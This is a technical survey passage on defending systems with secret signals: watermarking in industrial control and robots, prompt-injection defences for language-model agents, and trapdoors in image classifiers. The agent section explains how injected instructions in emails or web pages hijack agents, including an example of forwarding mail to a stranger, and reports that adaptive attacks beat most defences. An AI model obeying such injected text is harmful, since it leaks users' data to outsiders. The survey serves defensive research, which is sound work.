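An attacker who learns the excitation $e$ can include its effect in simulated readings and pass both tests, as the last row of the first table shows. An attacker who can read the commands and knows the control rule and the reports can recover $e$ by subtracting the rule's output from the command. An attacker could also learn $e$ if the random number generator is predictable.

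Stuxnet controlled the computers that issued the commands. A secret signal generated and checked on those computers would probably not have exposed it, because the malware could have read the signal or switched off the check. The operator would need to add the signal and test the response on a separate device that the attacker could not access.

### Several actuators, and generators on a grid

In a plant with several actuators, each actuator adds its own secret random signal and checks whether the reported measurements contain it. Satchidanandan and Kumar extend their theorem to such plants and show that it holds even if all the sensors are malicious and cooperate. They assume that the sensors measure the full state and that the matrix $B$, which describes how commands affect the state, has rank equal to the number of state variables. The plant therefore needs at least as many independent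 actuators as state variables.

Their extension to noisy readings of only part of the state is less well supported, because its proof inverts a matrix that has no inverse when the plant has more than one state variable. The result needs a different proof or extra conditions.

The rank condition would be hard to meet on an electricity grid. A model that tracked all 117 unknown angles of the 118-bus test grid would need at least 117 inputs with independent random signals, and distant meters might show a given generator's signal too faintly to test. An operator could still add secret random signals to the power settings of generators. Meters on nearby lines should show the response, which replayed or fabricated readings would lack. This could help expose false readings near those generators, but the theorem would not cover the whole grid.

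### Nonlinear plants

For a linear plant, engineers can calculate how much a replay increases the variance of the prediction errors. This calculation is much harder for a nonlinear plant because the effect of a command depends on the current state. Chen and colleagues instead use two bounds on how strongly the plant responds to a change in its input.

Imagine running the plant twice, with inputs $u_1$ and $u_2$ and outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$. If the runs start from the same state, the bounds are

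$$\gamma^-\,\lVert u_1-u_2\rVert \;\le\; \lVert y_1-y_2\rVert \;\le\; \gamma^+\,\lVert u_1-u_2\rVert,$$

where the double bars measure the size of a difference over the whole run. Different starting states loosen both bounds by an amount that depends on how far apart they are.

The lower bound helps detection because a recording contains the response to the old excitation, which must differ from the response to the new one by at least $\gamma^-$ times the difference between the two excitations. The upper bound limits how much the excitation can disturb the plant. An optimisation then searches for an excitation strong enough to detect a replay without disturbing the process too much. A second version designs the controller and the state estimator at the same time, which can give a better compromise.

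The method requires a plant and estimator that are stable in a particular sense, noise with a known limit, and an output that is a linear function of state and input. The lower bound is zero for any plant whose commands don't affect the output immediately, which includes many physical processes. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues suggest redefining the output to include a direct channel from the input. They tested their designs in numerical simulations.

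### Machine tools

A random signal of fixed strength disturbs a machine equally whether or not anyone is attacking it. *DynaMark* (Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the signal's strength during operation, and uses the term "dynamic watermarking" only for designs that do this. The system is for controllers of machine tools, which cut and drill parts. It repeats four steps.

1. The detector predicts the next position from the last one and the command, excitation included, and compares the prediction with the reported position.
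2. It raises an alarm if the error is too large, and uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of the probability that a replay is under way.
3. A neural network uses that probability and the latest reading to choose the variance of the next excitation, up to a fixed maximum.
4. The controller draws the excitation and adds it to the command.

The network learns by reinforcement learning, trying different choices and favouring those that earn a higher reward. The reward falls as the excitation grows and as the tool departs from the path it would otherwise have followed. It rises as the estimated probability of an attack moves away from 0.5 in either direction, so confident estimates raise the reward even when they are wrong.

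Aftabi and colleagues first tested DynaMark on a digital emulator of the Siemens Sinumerik 828D controller. At step 600, the attacker began replaying old position readings and reversing the sign of the commands sent to the machine. The detector raised its first alarm after one step in all 40 runs, and the estimated probability of an attack reached at least 0.95 within 15 steps. Detection took one step, rather than the 100 readings in the earlier example, because the emulator's position readings contain almost no noise.

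A strong fixed excitation also detected the attack quickly but disturbed the machine more in normal operation. A simpler rule, which increased the excitation in proportion to the estimated probability, was slower or less reliable. Under this rule, the excitation stays weak until the estimated probability rises, which happens slowly while the excitation is weak.

Training with parts of the reward removed shows how the goals conflict. These results come from separate runs on the same emulator.

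| Reward used in training | Average delay (steps) | Steps with an alarm during the attack (%) | Deviation in normal operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 1.0 | 69 | 0.00048 |
| Without detection confidence | 9.3 | 5 | 0.00003 |
| Excitation size only | 34.0 | 5 | 0.00003 |
| Detection confidence only | 0.0 | 100 | 0.047 |

The network trained only for confidence detected every attack immediately, but it moved the tool about 100 times as far off its path as the full version did.

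A second simulation used a mass on a nonlinear spring, with noise that produced more extreme values than a normal distribution. The researchers set the alarm threshold from simulated data rather than from a formula, and the estimated probability again rose quickly to 1 after the replay began.

The third test used a real stepper motor of the kind found in 3D printers. The researchers trained the network on an emulator of the motor, then attacked the motor itself with a replay and reversed commands. The estimated probability reached 1 within five samples.

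Excitation at its normal strength may not explain such a fast result. It peaked at about 0.009 square millivolts before the attack, which raises the variance of the position readings by only about a tenth of the noise variance. At that strength, the variance tests described earlier would need several hundred readings. The network may have increased the excitation after the first suspicious reading, or the recorded motion may not have matched what the motor was supposed to be doing. A single attack scenario on one motor isn't enough to determine which explanation is correct.

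Aftabi and colleagues also compared DynaMark on the emulator with two earlier methods that treat the motor as one linear system, although its behaviour changes with speed and direction. One of these methods adjusts the strength of the secret signal during operation, and the signal settled at a level so weak that the method almost never raised an alarm.

The researchers prove that limiting the excitation also keeps the machine's deviations within bounds if the controller already corrects small errors around its normal path. This guarantee covers the disturbance from the excitation but doesn't rule out the persistent position errors described above, and the emulator's model does have $a = 1$.

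### Cameras, and what to do after an alarm

An alarm shows that the readings are false but doesn't supply the true ones. Satchidanandan and Kumar propose disconnecting the malicious sensors, which is safe if the plant is stable without them. An unstable plant needs readings to stay under control. Aftabi and colleagues leave automatic recovery to future work.

*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) adds an emergency stop. In the simulation, a robot arm uses a camera to reach a target while avoiding a moving human arm. The attacker replaces the live images with a recording in which the human is somewhere else. No simple equation predicts the next image, so one neural network reduces each image to 64 numbers and another predicts how those numbers will change over the next four frames, given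 the commands and the secret random signal. The detector compares the predictions with what the camera appears to show.

| 30 simulated runs of each kind | Without excitation | With excitation |
|---|---|---|
| Replays detected only after they began | 0 | 29 |
| Runs without an attack that caused a false alarm | 0 | 6 |

In the remaining replay, the detector reported an attack before the replay started. The median detection delay was 1.23 seconds. At 0.14 metres a second, the average speed at the end of the runs without an emergency stop, a robot would travel 17 centimetres in that time.

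When the estimated probability of an attack stays above 0.9 for long enough, a supervisor program ignores the camera and brings the robot arm to a smooth halt using the robot's own position and speed sensors, which the attacker is assumed not to control. In a separate test, the robot came within 3 centimetres of the human arm in 20 of 30 replays without the stop and in none with it. The stop raised the smallest clearance from 2.3 to 12.2 centimetres. Two of the 30 stops came before the attack had begun.

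The six false alarms in 30 ordinary runs would be a serious problem in a factory, where each one could interrupt work. No false alarms occurred without excitation, perhaps because the network predicts images less accurately when random signals disturb the robot's movements. Parameshwaran and colleagues plan to improve the predictions and to test physical robots. They assume that the attacker can't observe the excitation, but someone who could see the arm's live movements closely enough might estimate it.

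### Devices that mark their own signal

A thermometer that only measures the weather has no command to which an operator could add excitation. Ferdowsi and Saad (2017), in *Deep Learning-Based Dynamic Watermarking for Secure Signal Authentication*, have the device mark its output instead. This leaves the physical process undisturbed, though it slightly alters the readings. The basic version hides one bit $s$, either +1 or −1, in every $n$ samples of the signal $y$:

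$$m(t) = y(t) + \beta\, s\, p(t).$$

The pattern $p$ is a secret sequence of +1s and −1s, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the mark. The receiver, a central server, multiplies each sample by the matching entry of $p$, adds the results and divides by $\beta n$. The mark then contributes exactly $s$, while the signal mostly cancels out. If the signal has standard deviation $\sigma$, the receiver gets the bit wrong with probability

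$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{erfc}\!\left(\frac{\beta\sqrt{n}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where erfc is the complementary error function. With $\sigma = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $n = 25$, this is about 0.6%. If the received bits differ from the expected ones, the server raises an alarm.

An eavesdropper can recover a mark that never changes by adding up many recorded windows. Over 100 windows, the mark grows 100-fold while the random parts of the signal grow only about tenfold, so the mark in the example would have size 50 and the signal about 10. Ferdowsi and Saad therefore change the bits from window to window. A neural network in the device derives them from statistical features of the current signal, such as variance and skewness. The server uses a second network to extract both the bits and the features, and checks that they agree.

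Changing the bit between windows prevents an eavesdropper from recovering $p$ just by adding up the windows. A different bit reverses the sign of the whole pattern, but the mark's contribution to the product of any two samples stays the same, so an eavesdropper who averaged those products might still recover $p$.

In simulations with recorded accelerometer data, messages arrived with almost 100% reliability and a detection delay of under one second. One setting used 25 samples for each of 25 bits at 1,000 samples a second, for a total of 0.625 seconds.

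Ferdowsi and Saad consider attackers who compromise either the device or its connection to the server, but their method is much better suited to attackers on the connection. An attacker who controls the device has its key and network, and so can mark false readings correctly. An attacker on the connection may still succeed by replaying an old window of readings, because the bits in that window match its own features. The server would detect the replay only if the networks also used earlier windows or the key had changed.

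| Attack | Authentication code added by the sensor | Excitation in the commands | Mark added by the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing readings in transit | Detected | Detected after enough readings, if the change lasts | Detected |
| Replaying old readings | Detected if the message has a counter or timestamp | Detected after enough readings | May succeed |
| Sending false readings from a compromised sensor | Not detected | Detected under the theorem's assumptions | Not detected |

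An operator could combine the random signal with authentication codes, which detect a change immediately and don't disturb the plant. The operator would then need the signal mainly to detect compromised sensors, and could make it weaker if slower detection were acceptable.

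## Language-model agents: text an outsider can write

A controller treats whatever a sensor reports as a measurement, even if the report is false. Programs built on language models have a further weakness, because text they receive as data can also act as a command.

A language model is a neural network that reads text and generates a continuation. An agent is a program that lets a language model use tools, for example to search a mailbox, fetch a web page or make a payment. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a common design. The program sends the model the conversation so far and a description of the tools. The model outputs either an answer for the user or a request to run a tool. After a request, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything to the model again.

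### Who writes each part of the input

| Part of the input | Who normally writes it | How an outsider could write to it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (standing instructions) | The developer | By breaking into the developer's systems |
| User's request | The user | By getting the user to paste in outside text |
| Web pages | Whoever runs the site or can post on it | By publishing a page or a comment |
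| Emails | Anyone who has the address | By sending one |
| Tool results | Depends on the tool | Easily for a public web search, rarely for a company database |
| Stored memory | The agent, in earlier sessions | Through outside text that the agent read and saved |

As with loan records, which text can be trusted depends on the attacker. A company database, for example, is a safe source only if the attacker isn't on the staff. Costa and colleagues trust the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the user's request. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, treat stored memory, the output of other agents and everything the agent retrieves as untrusted.

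In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in text that an agent will read, so that the agent carries them out as if its user had given them. For example, a user asks for a summary of an email, and the email contains an instruction to forward the newest message in the mailbox to a stranger. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) note in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* that this can also happen by accident, when an agent acts on an instruction that the writer meant for a human reader.

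### How the division gets lost

The program fetches each piece of text itself, so it can identify its source. It stores each message with a role, such as "user" or "tool". But before the model runs, software joins all the messages into one string and splits that string into tokens, which are short pieces of text.

The string still contains special markers where one role ends and the next begins. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *SecPO* that well-written software stops untrusted text from producing a genuine marker, so an outsider cannot turn an email into a user message. The outsider can still write text that looks like a user message, and the model may treat it as one.

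Nothing in a standard model's structure prevents this. The model combines information from different tokens through attention, which gives each pair of tokens a score. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, write the score as

$$a_{ij} = \frac{h_i^{\top} h_j}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are lists of $d$ numbers that represent the two tokens. The formula has no term for who wrote either token. A model can learn to take account of the role markers, but it has to learn this from examples, like everything else.

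Databases once had a similar problem, when text typed into a web form could become part of a database command. Developers solved it by fixing the structure of the command before inserting the user's text. Narisetty and colleagues explain that this worked because database commands have a strict grammar, which ordinary language lacks.

An outsider cannot edit the user's request, just as a loan applicant cannot edit the credit bureau's file. But an outsider's email can change how much the request influences a language model's output, whereas a linear credit model gives the bureau's entries the same weights whatever the applicant enters.

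### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues introduced in 2024, alters untrusted text so that the model can recognise it throughout. The system prompt describes the alteration and tells the model not to follow instructions in the altered text. The table shows each of the three versions applied to the sentence "Lunch is at noon", and how often attacks succeeded when OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised documents.

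| Version | What the model receives | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | Lunch is at noon | 50–60% |
| Delimiting | <<Lunch is at noon>> | About half as many |
| Datamarking | Lunch^is^at^noon | About 3% |
| Encoding (base64) | THVuY2ggaXMgYXQgbm9vbg== | 0.0% |

In the main result, the attack success rate fell from over 50% to below 2%. The tests used models from 2023 or earlier and 1,000 artificial documents, each containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword. Datamarking did not reduce performance on ordinary language tasks. Encoding made GPT-3.5-Turbo much worse at them because the model often decoded the text wrongly, but GPT-4 handled encoded text well.

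Hines and colleagues warned that an attacker who learned the delimiters could insert them too. For datamarking, they suggested a reserved character that doesn't occur in normal text. The program can delete any copies of that character from incoming documents before adding its own.

Later work gave less encouraging results. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version for Google's Gemini models that inserted a marker after every eight characters of an email's sender, subject and body. It worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an injection, and seems to have helped less by showing the model where the text came from. Google's researchers expected it to work poorly in some languages.

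*PARSE* (Pai, 2026) tested spotlighting on 122 tasks built from real company filings, regulations, medical abstracts and similar documents. The injected text imitated each document's professional language. Spotlighting reduced successful attacks from 31 (25.4%) to 23 (18.9%), but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of defences tested. It did not harm ordinary work; the agent completed 92.6% of its tasks with spotlighting and 91.8% without. A language model wrote the injected text and nobody checked it by hand, so a skilled human attacker might have done better.

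### What happens when the attacker adapts

These tests used attacks that were not tailored to the defence. In 2025, Nasr and others designed new attacks against each of twelve published defences, most of which had been reported to stop almost all attacks. Narisetty and colleagues report that the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, and more than 95% against spotlighting.

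Attackers also benefit from repeated attempts. According to figures that Narisetty and colleagues cite for Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, attacks in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, a hundred attempts would produce at least one success 99% of the time. The actual rate was lower, probably because some situations were much harder to attack than others.

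Training a model to ignore injected instructions had not solved the problem either. Meta-SecAlign, which Chen and colleagues call the best-defended earlier model, has a separate message role for untrusted data and was trained not to follow instructions in it. The strongest adaptive attacks still succeeded against it more than 95% of the time.

### Why some model can undo any reversible mark

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a formal reason why marking cannot guarantee security. It compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same restrictions, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The agent is insecure if an injection reveals something about the user's data that the attacker could not have learned from the reference agent. Under this definition, an assistant that sends its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting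 can be secure, because the reference agent would send it too.

Let $v$ be a piece of untrusted text and $\text{mark}(v)$ its marked version. Let $\text{parse}(v)$ be the action that a model takes after reading $v$, or nothing if it treats $v$ as data. The marking must be reversible, meaning that no two texts have the same marked version. Now take a model that obeys an injection in unmarked text, and define a second model by

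$$\text{parse}'(w) = \text{parse}(\text{mark}^{-1}(w)).$$

When this second model reads the marked text, it takes the action

$$\text{parse}'(\text{mark}(v)) = \text{parse}(\text{mark}^{-1}(\text{mark}(v))) = \text{parse}(v).$$

The second model therefore leaks the same data as the first, no matter how elaborate the marking is. Dongol also proves that the agent in his example is secure if its model respects the marking. He checked his proofs with Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

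The argument concerns the worst possible model, so it doesn't predict how often real models will fail. The worst case is still plausible, because a model has to read through the marks to summarise a document, and one that can decode base64 to find a fact in the document can also decode an instruction there.

Keeping the mark secret stops an outsider from forging it, as with the secret signal in a control system's commands, but doesn't remove the problem. The control system checks for its signal with a fixed statistical test, whereas a mark's effect on a language model depends on what the model has learned.

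A program could instead delete instructions from the text before the model reads it, but it would have to remove everything the model would obey. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained a small model to do this. It reduced the attack success rate from over 40% to about 2% on average and reduced usefulness by about 1%. However, the tests left out attacks that use optimisation, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the most sophisticated attacks might get past the filter.

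Training can also make a model follow its marks more reliably. Chen and colleagues generate strong attacks during training and teach the model to answer an injected input as the original model would answer it without the injection. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle email, banking and similar tasks, the strongest attack, given 800 attempts at each task, succeeded in 8.8% of cases against the trained model and 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. The trained model was about as useful as the original on nine other tests of ordinary performance.

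### A separate channel for the origin of each token

Zhang and colleagues change the model's structure so that it receives each token's origin separately from the text. The program gives every token a number, which they call its ring.

| Ring | Origin |
|---|---|
| 0 | System prompt |
| 1 | The model's own earlier output |
| 2 | The user, and other content the developer permits |
| 3 | Untrusted outside sources |

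An outsider can choose the words of an email but not the ring that the program assigns to them. The model adds a learned list of numbers for the ring to each token's representation, and also adds a term to the attention score:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + B_{r_i,\,r_j}.$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are computed from the two tokens, and $r_i$ and $r_j$ are their rings. The table $B$ has 16 entries. At the start of training, an entry is a large negative number if it applies when a token from ring 1 or 2 attends to one from ring 3, and zero otherwise. Attention weights grow exponentially with the score, so an entry of −10 would divide an untrusted token's weight by about 22,000 relative to the others.

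Zhang and colleagues first adapted existing models to the new parts by training them on 105,000 ordinary examples. They then trained the models to ignore ring 3, using 60,200 examples, of which 24,079 contained injections. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model from Meta.

| Test | Original model | Trained without the origin channel | Trained with it | Same model, table $B$ set to zero |
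|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of task as in training | 32.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 72.0 |
| Classifying text | 21.3 | 2.3 | 0.03 | 77.8 |
| Classifying text, second set | 24.1 | 8.6 | 0.0 | 89.7 |
| Mathematics problems | 17.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 67.6 |

Most of this model's resistance came from ordinary training. The origin channel helped more on unfamiliar tasks, most of all for Mistral-7B, another small model. There it lowered the attack success rate on the first classification set from 17.8% to 0.03%. Setting $B$ to zero made LLaMA easier to attack than it had been originally, so the trained model relied on that table to resist attacks.

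Two adaptive attacks with full access to the LLaMA model succeeded less than 2% of the time, compared with about 50% against the original. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that no wording can change a token's ring. However, wording does affect $k_j$, and a finite negative number in $B$ can in principle be outweighed, so the design does not guarantee these low success rates.

The loss of usefulness is harder to judge. On 805 general requests, a judging model preferred the modified LLaMA to the original 48.8% of the time, where 50% would mean they were equally good. For Mistral, the figure was 42.7%. These comparisons measure general skill, not how well the model uses outside documents.

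Zhang and colleagues accept that the design suppresses everything in ring 3, including useful facts. In their training data, they put only the injected sentence in ring 3 and left the document around it in ring 2. A real program that receives an email from a stranger has no label marking the injected sentence. If it puts the whole email in ring 3, the model can hardly summarise it, and if it puts the email in ring 2, the injection has the same standing as the user's words. The near-zero attack success rates therefore measure how well the channel works when someone has already found the injection.

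### Tracking origin outside the model

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is designed on the assumption that injections will sometimes deceive the model, so it limits what the agent can do afterwards. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the price in a caterer's latest email and send it to Anna.

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: fetch the email, extract the price, send the price to Anna.
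2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the price.
3. Separate software runs the program. It attaches a tag to every value that records where the value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the tags against a policy and blocks the call if it breaks a rule.

An injection in the email can change the price Anna receives, but it cannot add a recipient or a payment, because the planning model never reads the email. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that none of the injections it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, which makes it slower and more expensive.

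Fides, a system by Costa and colleagues, lets an agent plan as it works. It labels each piece of data for integrity (trusted or not) and confidentiality (who may see it). Data made from several pieces is trusted only if every piece is. When a tool returns untrusted text, Fides stores the text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name, so what the model reads stays trusted. If the plan depends on the text, a second model without tools reads it and answers in a fixed format, such as a date or a yes or no. Fides then checks the labels against a policy before allowing each tool call.

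With suitable policies, Fides stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With the policy checks off, attacks succeeded against every design tested, including Fides, so the protection comes from the checks and not from hiding the text. The variables helped Fides complete more tasks than a basic agent under the same policies, which block a basic agent from acting as soon as it reads something untrusted. The gain was 8% with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 16% with its o1 model. With the checks off, the extra machinery reduced usefulness by 6.3%.

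Costa and colleagues define the tasks that suit such designs. Let $D$ be the set of possible contents of the user's data, and $S(d)$ the set of action sequences that complete the task when the contents are $d$. The task is data independent if

$$\bigcap_{d \in D} S(d) \neq \varnothing,$$

meaning that at least one sequence works whatever the data contain. Forwarding the caterer's email to Anna is data independent. "Do the jobs due today on my to-do list" is not, because the agent has to read the list to know what to do. If outsiders can write to that list, a secure system must block the work or ask the user to approve each step. Narisetty and colleagues warn that people tire of such requests, and call tasks of this kind the deepest open problem for these systems.

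Dongol's proofs show the same trade-off. Under the simplest safe rule, once the agent reads untrusted text, it loses every tool that an injection could misuse. He proves that this rule prevents leaks through injected tool calls for a wide range of model behaviour, but an agent that has to reply to an email can no longer do so. An agent with tags like CaMeL's is also secure in his model, but only because the policy blocks the legitimate reply as well as the malicious one.

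Tags on values can also miss information that the agent reveals by its choices. In another of Dongol's examples, the agent sends a 1 or a 0, depending on an answer from the second model. Both numbers are harmless and pass the check. But an injection can make the answer depend on the user's private notes, so the attacker learns something about the notes from the number. CaMeL has a stricter mode intended to prevent this, which Dongol has not yet analysed.

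Nobody has yet attacked these systems as thoroughly as Nasr and others attacked the twelve earlier defences. Narisetty and colleagues tested one of them, Progent, which checks each tool call against rules on tool names and arguments. On a small open model, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to it did no better, at 2.6%. The share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%. The study comes from a company's research group and is not peer reviewed, and its single adaptive attack may have been weak.

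All these systems depend on correct labels. Narisetty and colleagues note that the deployed version of Fides treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. A single unlabelled tool that returns text from the public web would then let outsiders give the agent text that Fides treats as trusted.

Origin channels require access to the model's weights, so a company that rents a commercial model cannot add them. CaMeL and Fides work with rented models, but the developer has to rebuild the agent to use either system. For an agent that can move money or reveal private data, CaMeL and Fides are currently the better choice because their restrictions operate outside the model and still apply when it follows an injected instruction.

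### False statements with correct labels

Some attacks contain no instructions, so a defence that looks for instructions cannot detect them. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, consider agents that help investigators examine a suspect's phone or computer. The agent has to read the contents closely, but the suspect may have written much of them and could include a fabricated chat log that blames somebody else.

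An origin label doesn't help here either, because the program can correctly label the chat log as coming from the suspect's phone, but the genuine messages on that phone have the same label. Suppressing everything with that label would leave nothing to investigate. CaMeL could stop the log from triggering an unauthorised action, but not from leading to a false conclusion in a report, and its designers explicitly excluded this kind of harm.

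Planted claims don't always work. Breitinger and colleagues cite a test of eight code-review models in which comments claiming that the code had already been audited did not significantly change the models' verdicts.

A false statement can also lead to a harmful action that the agent has permission to take. Suppose an agent's job is to pay invoices, and a fraudster sends a forged one. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing an agent's behaviour with a written profile of its purpose, which can expose permitted actions that do not fit that purpose. But paying the forged invoice would fit the profile, because this agent's purpose is to pay invoices.

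The agent could compare the invoice with the company's own purchase orders, which the fraudster cannot edit. In the water network, flow meters that had not been tampered with exposed a false tank level in the same way. An investigator could check a chat log against the phone company's records, although these might show that two people exchanged messages but not what they wrote.

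## Patterns planted in a model to catch adversarial inputs

An image classifier often receives only a photograph, with no separate records to check it against, as a company can check an invoice against its purchase orders. Whoever supplies the photograph can change every pixel, so the defender has no immutable features to rely on. But the defender controls how the model is trained, and can use training to influence which changes an attacker finds.

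*Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019) proposed planting deliberate weaknesses, called trapdoors, in a classifier. An attack that searches for a small change leading to a wrong label should find a trapdoor first, because trapdoors are easier to exploit than the model's natural weaknesses. The defender knows what each trapdoor does inside the model, so they can recognise inputs that use it.

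### How a trapdoor works

Each trapdoor protects one label that an attacker might want the model to give, such as a particular person's name in a face recognition system.

1. The defender chooses a secret pattern, blends it faintly into some of the training images and gives those images the protected label.
2. The model trains on these images together with the ordinary ones, so it learns to give the protected label whenever the pattern is present.
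3. The defender adds the pattern to many images and records the average activations it causes. These are the numbers that the network computes just before its final layer.
4. When the model gives a new image the protected label, the defender compares that image's activations with the recorded average and flags the image if they are too similar.

In the first step, a pixel with value $x_i$ becomes

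$$x'_i = (1 - m_i)\,x_i + m_i\,\delta_i,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the pattern's value at that pixel. The weight $m_i$ is 0.1 inside the pattern and 0 elsewhere. A pixel of brightness 200 changes to 185 if the pattern's value there is 50.

Write $g(x)$ for the activations of image $x$ and $\Delta$ for the change that adds the pattern. The recorded average, called the signature, is

$$S_\Delta = \mathbb{E}_x\,[\,g(x + \Delta)\,],$$

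and the defender flags an image if

$$\cos(g(x), S_\Delta) = \frac{g(x)\cdot S_\Delta}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert S_\Delta\rVert} > \phi.$$

This cosine is 1 when two lists of activations are in the same proportions, whatever their magnitude. Suppose the signature is (3, 4, 0) and the threshold $\phi$ is 0.8. An image with activations (6, 8, 1) scores 0.995, so the defender flags it, while one with activations (4, 0, 3) scores 0.48 and passes. The defender sets $\phi$ using ordinary images, for example so that 5% of them score above it.

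### Detection rates against ordinary attacks

Shan and colleagues planted a trapdoor for every label in four classifiers and attacked each classifier with six standard methods. The attackers had full access to the model but did not adapt to the defence. The table gives the lowest and highest detection rates among the six attacks when the detector wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary images.

| Images | Labels | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) |
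|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 94.1 | 100 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 95.6 | 98.3 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR10) | 10 | 94.0 | 100 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 94.8 | 100 |

The trapdoors lowered accuracy on ordinary images by at most 1.04 percentage points. The false alarms could be a bigger problem, since a service receiving 10,000 ordinary images a day would flag about 500 of them.

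The team also tested attackers who knew that the model had trapdoors. One attacker retrained a copy of the model to remove them, then used that copy to create adversarial examples. At most 6.7% of these worked on the original. Another attacker trained a substitute on the model's outputs, but the substitute also learned the trapdoors, and the defender still caught over 95% of the resulting attacks.

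Shan and colleagues prove that an input whose activations closely match those of trapdoored images will very probably be misclassified as the protected label. They acknowledge that this does not prove every attack must use the trapdoor. They relied on experiments to support the claim that attackers would use it.

### Carlini's partial break

Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, tested the basic version of the defence with an attack designed for it. The attack looked for an image that gets the wrong label, as standard attacks do, but also kept the image's activations unlike the signature. Detection fell to 0% within the original limit on pixel changes, even with the threshold set loosely enough to flag 10% of ordinary images.

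The area under the ROC curve fell to 0.02, compared with 0.5 for random guessing, so the adversarial images almost always resembled the trapdoor less than ordinary images did. A defender could use a two-sided test, like the one for missing noise in an electricity grid, to flag unusually low similarity as well, but an attacker who knew this could aim for an ordinary level of similarity.

Keeping the signature secret didn't help, because the defence relies on ordinary attacks producing activations close to it. An attacker can run such attacks and estimate the signature from the results. A trapdoor stays the same until the defender retrains the model, whereas the controller in a control system draws a new random signal at every step.

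Shan and colleagues had already tried an adaptive attack with the same kind of objective, and it had failed. Carlini could not explain why his version succeeded. He broke the defence two and a half hours after first inspecting the code. As with the loan models, the failure of one attack was little evidence that stronger ones would fail. Shan and colleagues concluded that papers proposing defences should include more rigorous attacks tailored to those defences.

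The researchers also amended the defence so that each check uses a small random selection of neurons. On handwritten digits, an attacker who knew the signature succeeded nearly 90% of the time against the basic version. Checking a random 5% of the neurons lowered the success rate to about 40%. The researchers call these results preliminary, and Carlini did not test the amended version.

*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) describes a version of the defence that ignores a random sample of neurons. The paper's attack evaded the detector on CIFAR-10, and the defence's designers confirmed this.

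The detection rates of 94% and above thus apply to attackers who did not adapt. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) found that defences for image classifiers often work only against particular types of attack, and that none covers all of them. Before relying on a trapdoor, a developer should ask for a test in which the attacker knows how the detector works, including how it selects neurons.

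### Attacks on watermarks as attacks on classifiers

Researchers who hide watermarks in images had faced attackers of this kind for years. A watermark detector decides whether an image contains the owner's mark, and someone who wants to distribute illegal copies tries to remove the mark without spoiling the image. Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2018) point out in *Forgotten Siblings* that this person is doing the same search as someone carrying out an evasion attack.

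Let $t$ be a change to the input and $d(t)$ its size. An attacker on a classifier $f$ wants the smallest change that produces a chosen answer $y^*$:

$$\min_t\ d(t) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x + t) = y^*.$$

An attacker on a watermark detector $g$ starts from a marked image $\tilde{x}$ and wants the answer $y^-$, meaning "no watermark":

$$\min_t\ d(t) \quad \text{such that} \quad g(\tilde{x} + t) = y^-.$$

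In both cases, an attacker who sees only the model's answers has to locate a decision boundary by sending inputs. One method starts with two inputs that get different answers, tries the point halfway between them, keeps the half in which the answer changes, and repeats. Ten queries narrow the boundary's position to 1/1,024 of the original distance between the two inputs.

Quiring and colleagues first used the parallel to attack Broken Arrows, an image watermarking scheme. They trained a neural network on marked images and their unmarked originals to imitate the scheme's detector, then ran an evasion attack on the network. The attack removed the watermark from all 250 test images. On average, the resulting images differed from the unmarked originals by the equivalent of less than three of the 255 brightness levels per pixel. However, the attacker needed access to the detector and many images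 marked with the same key.

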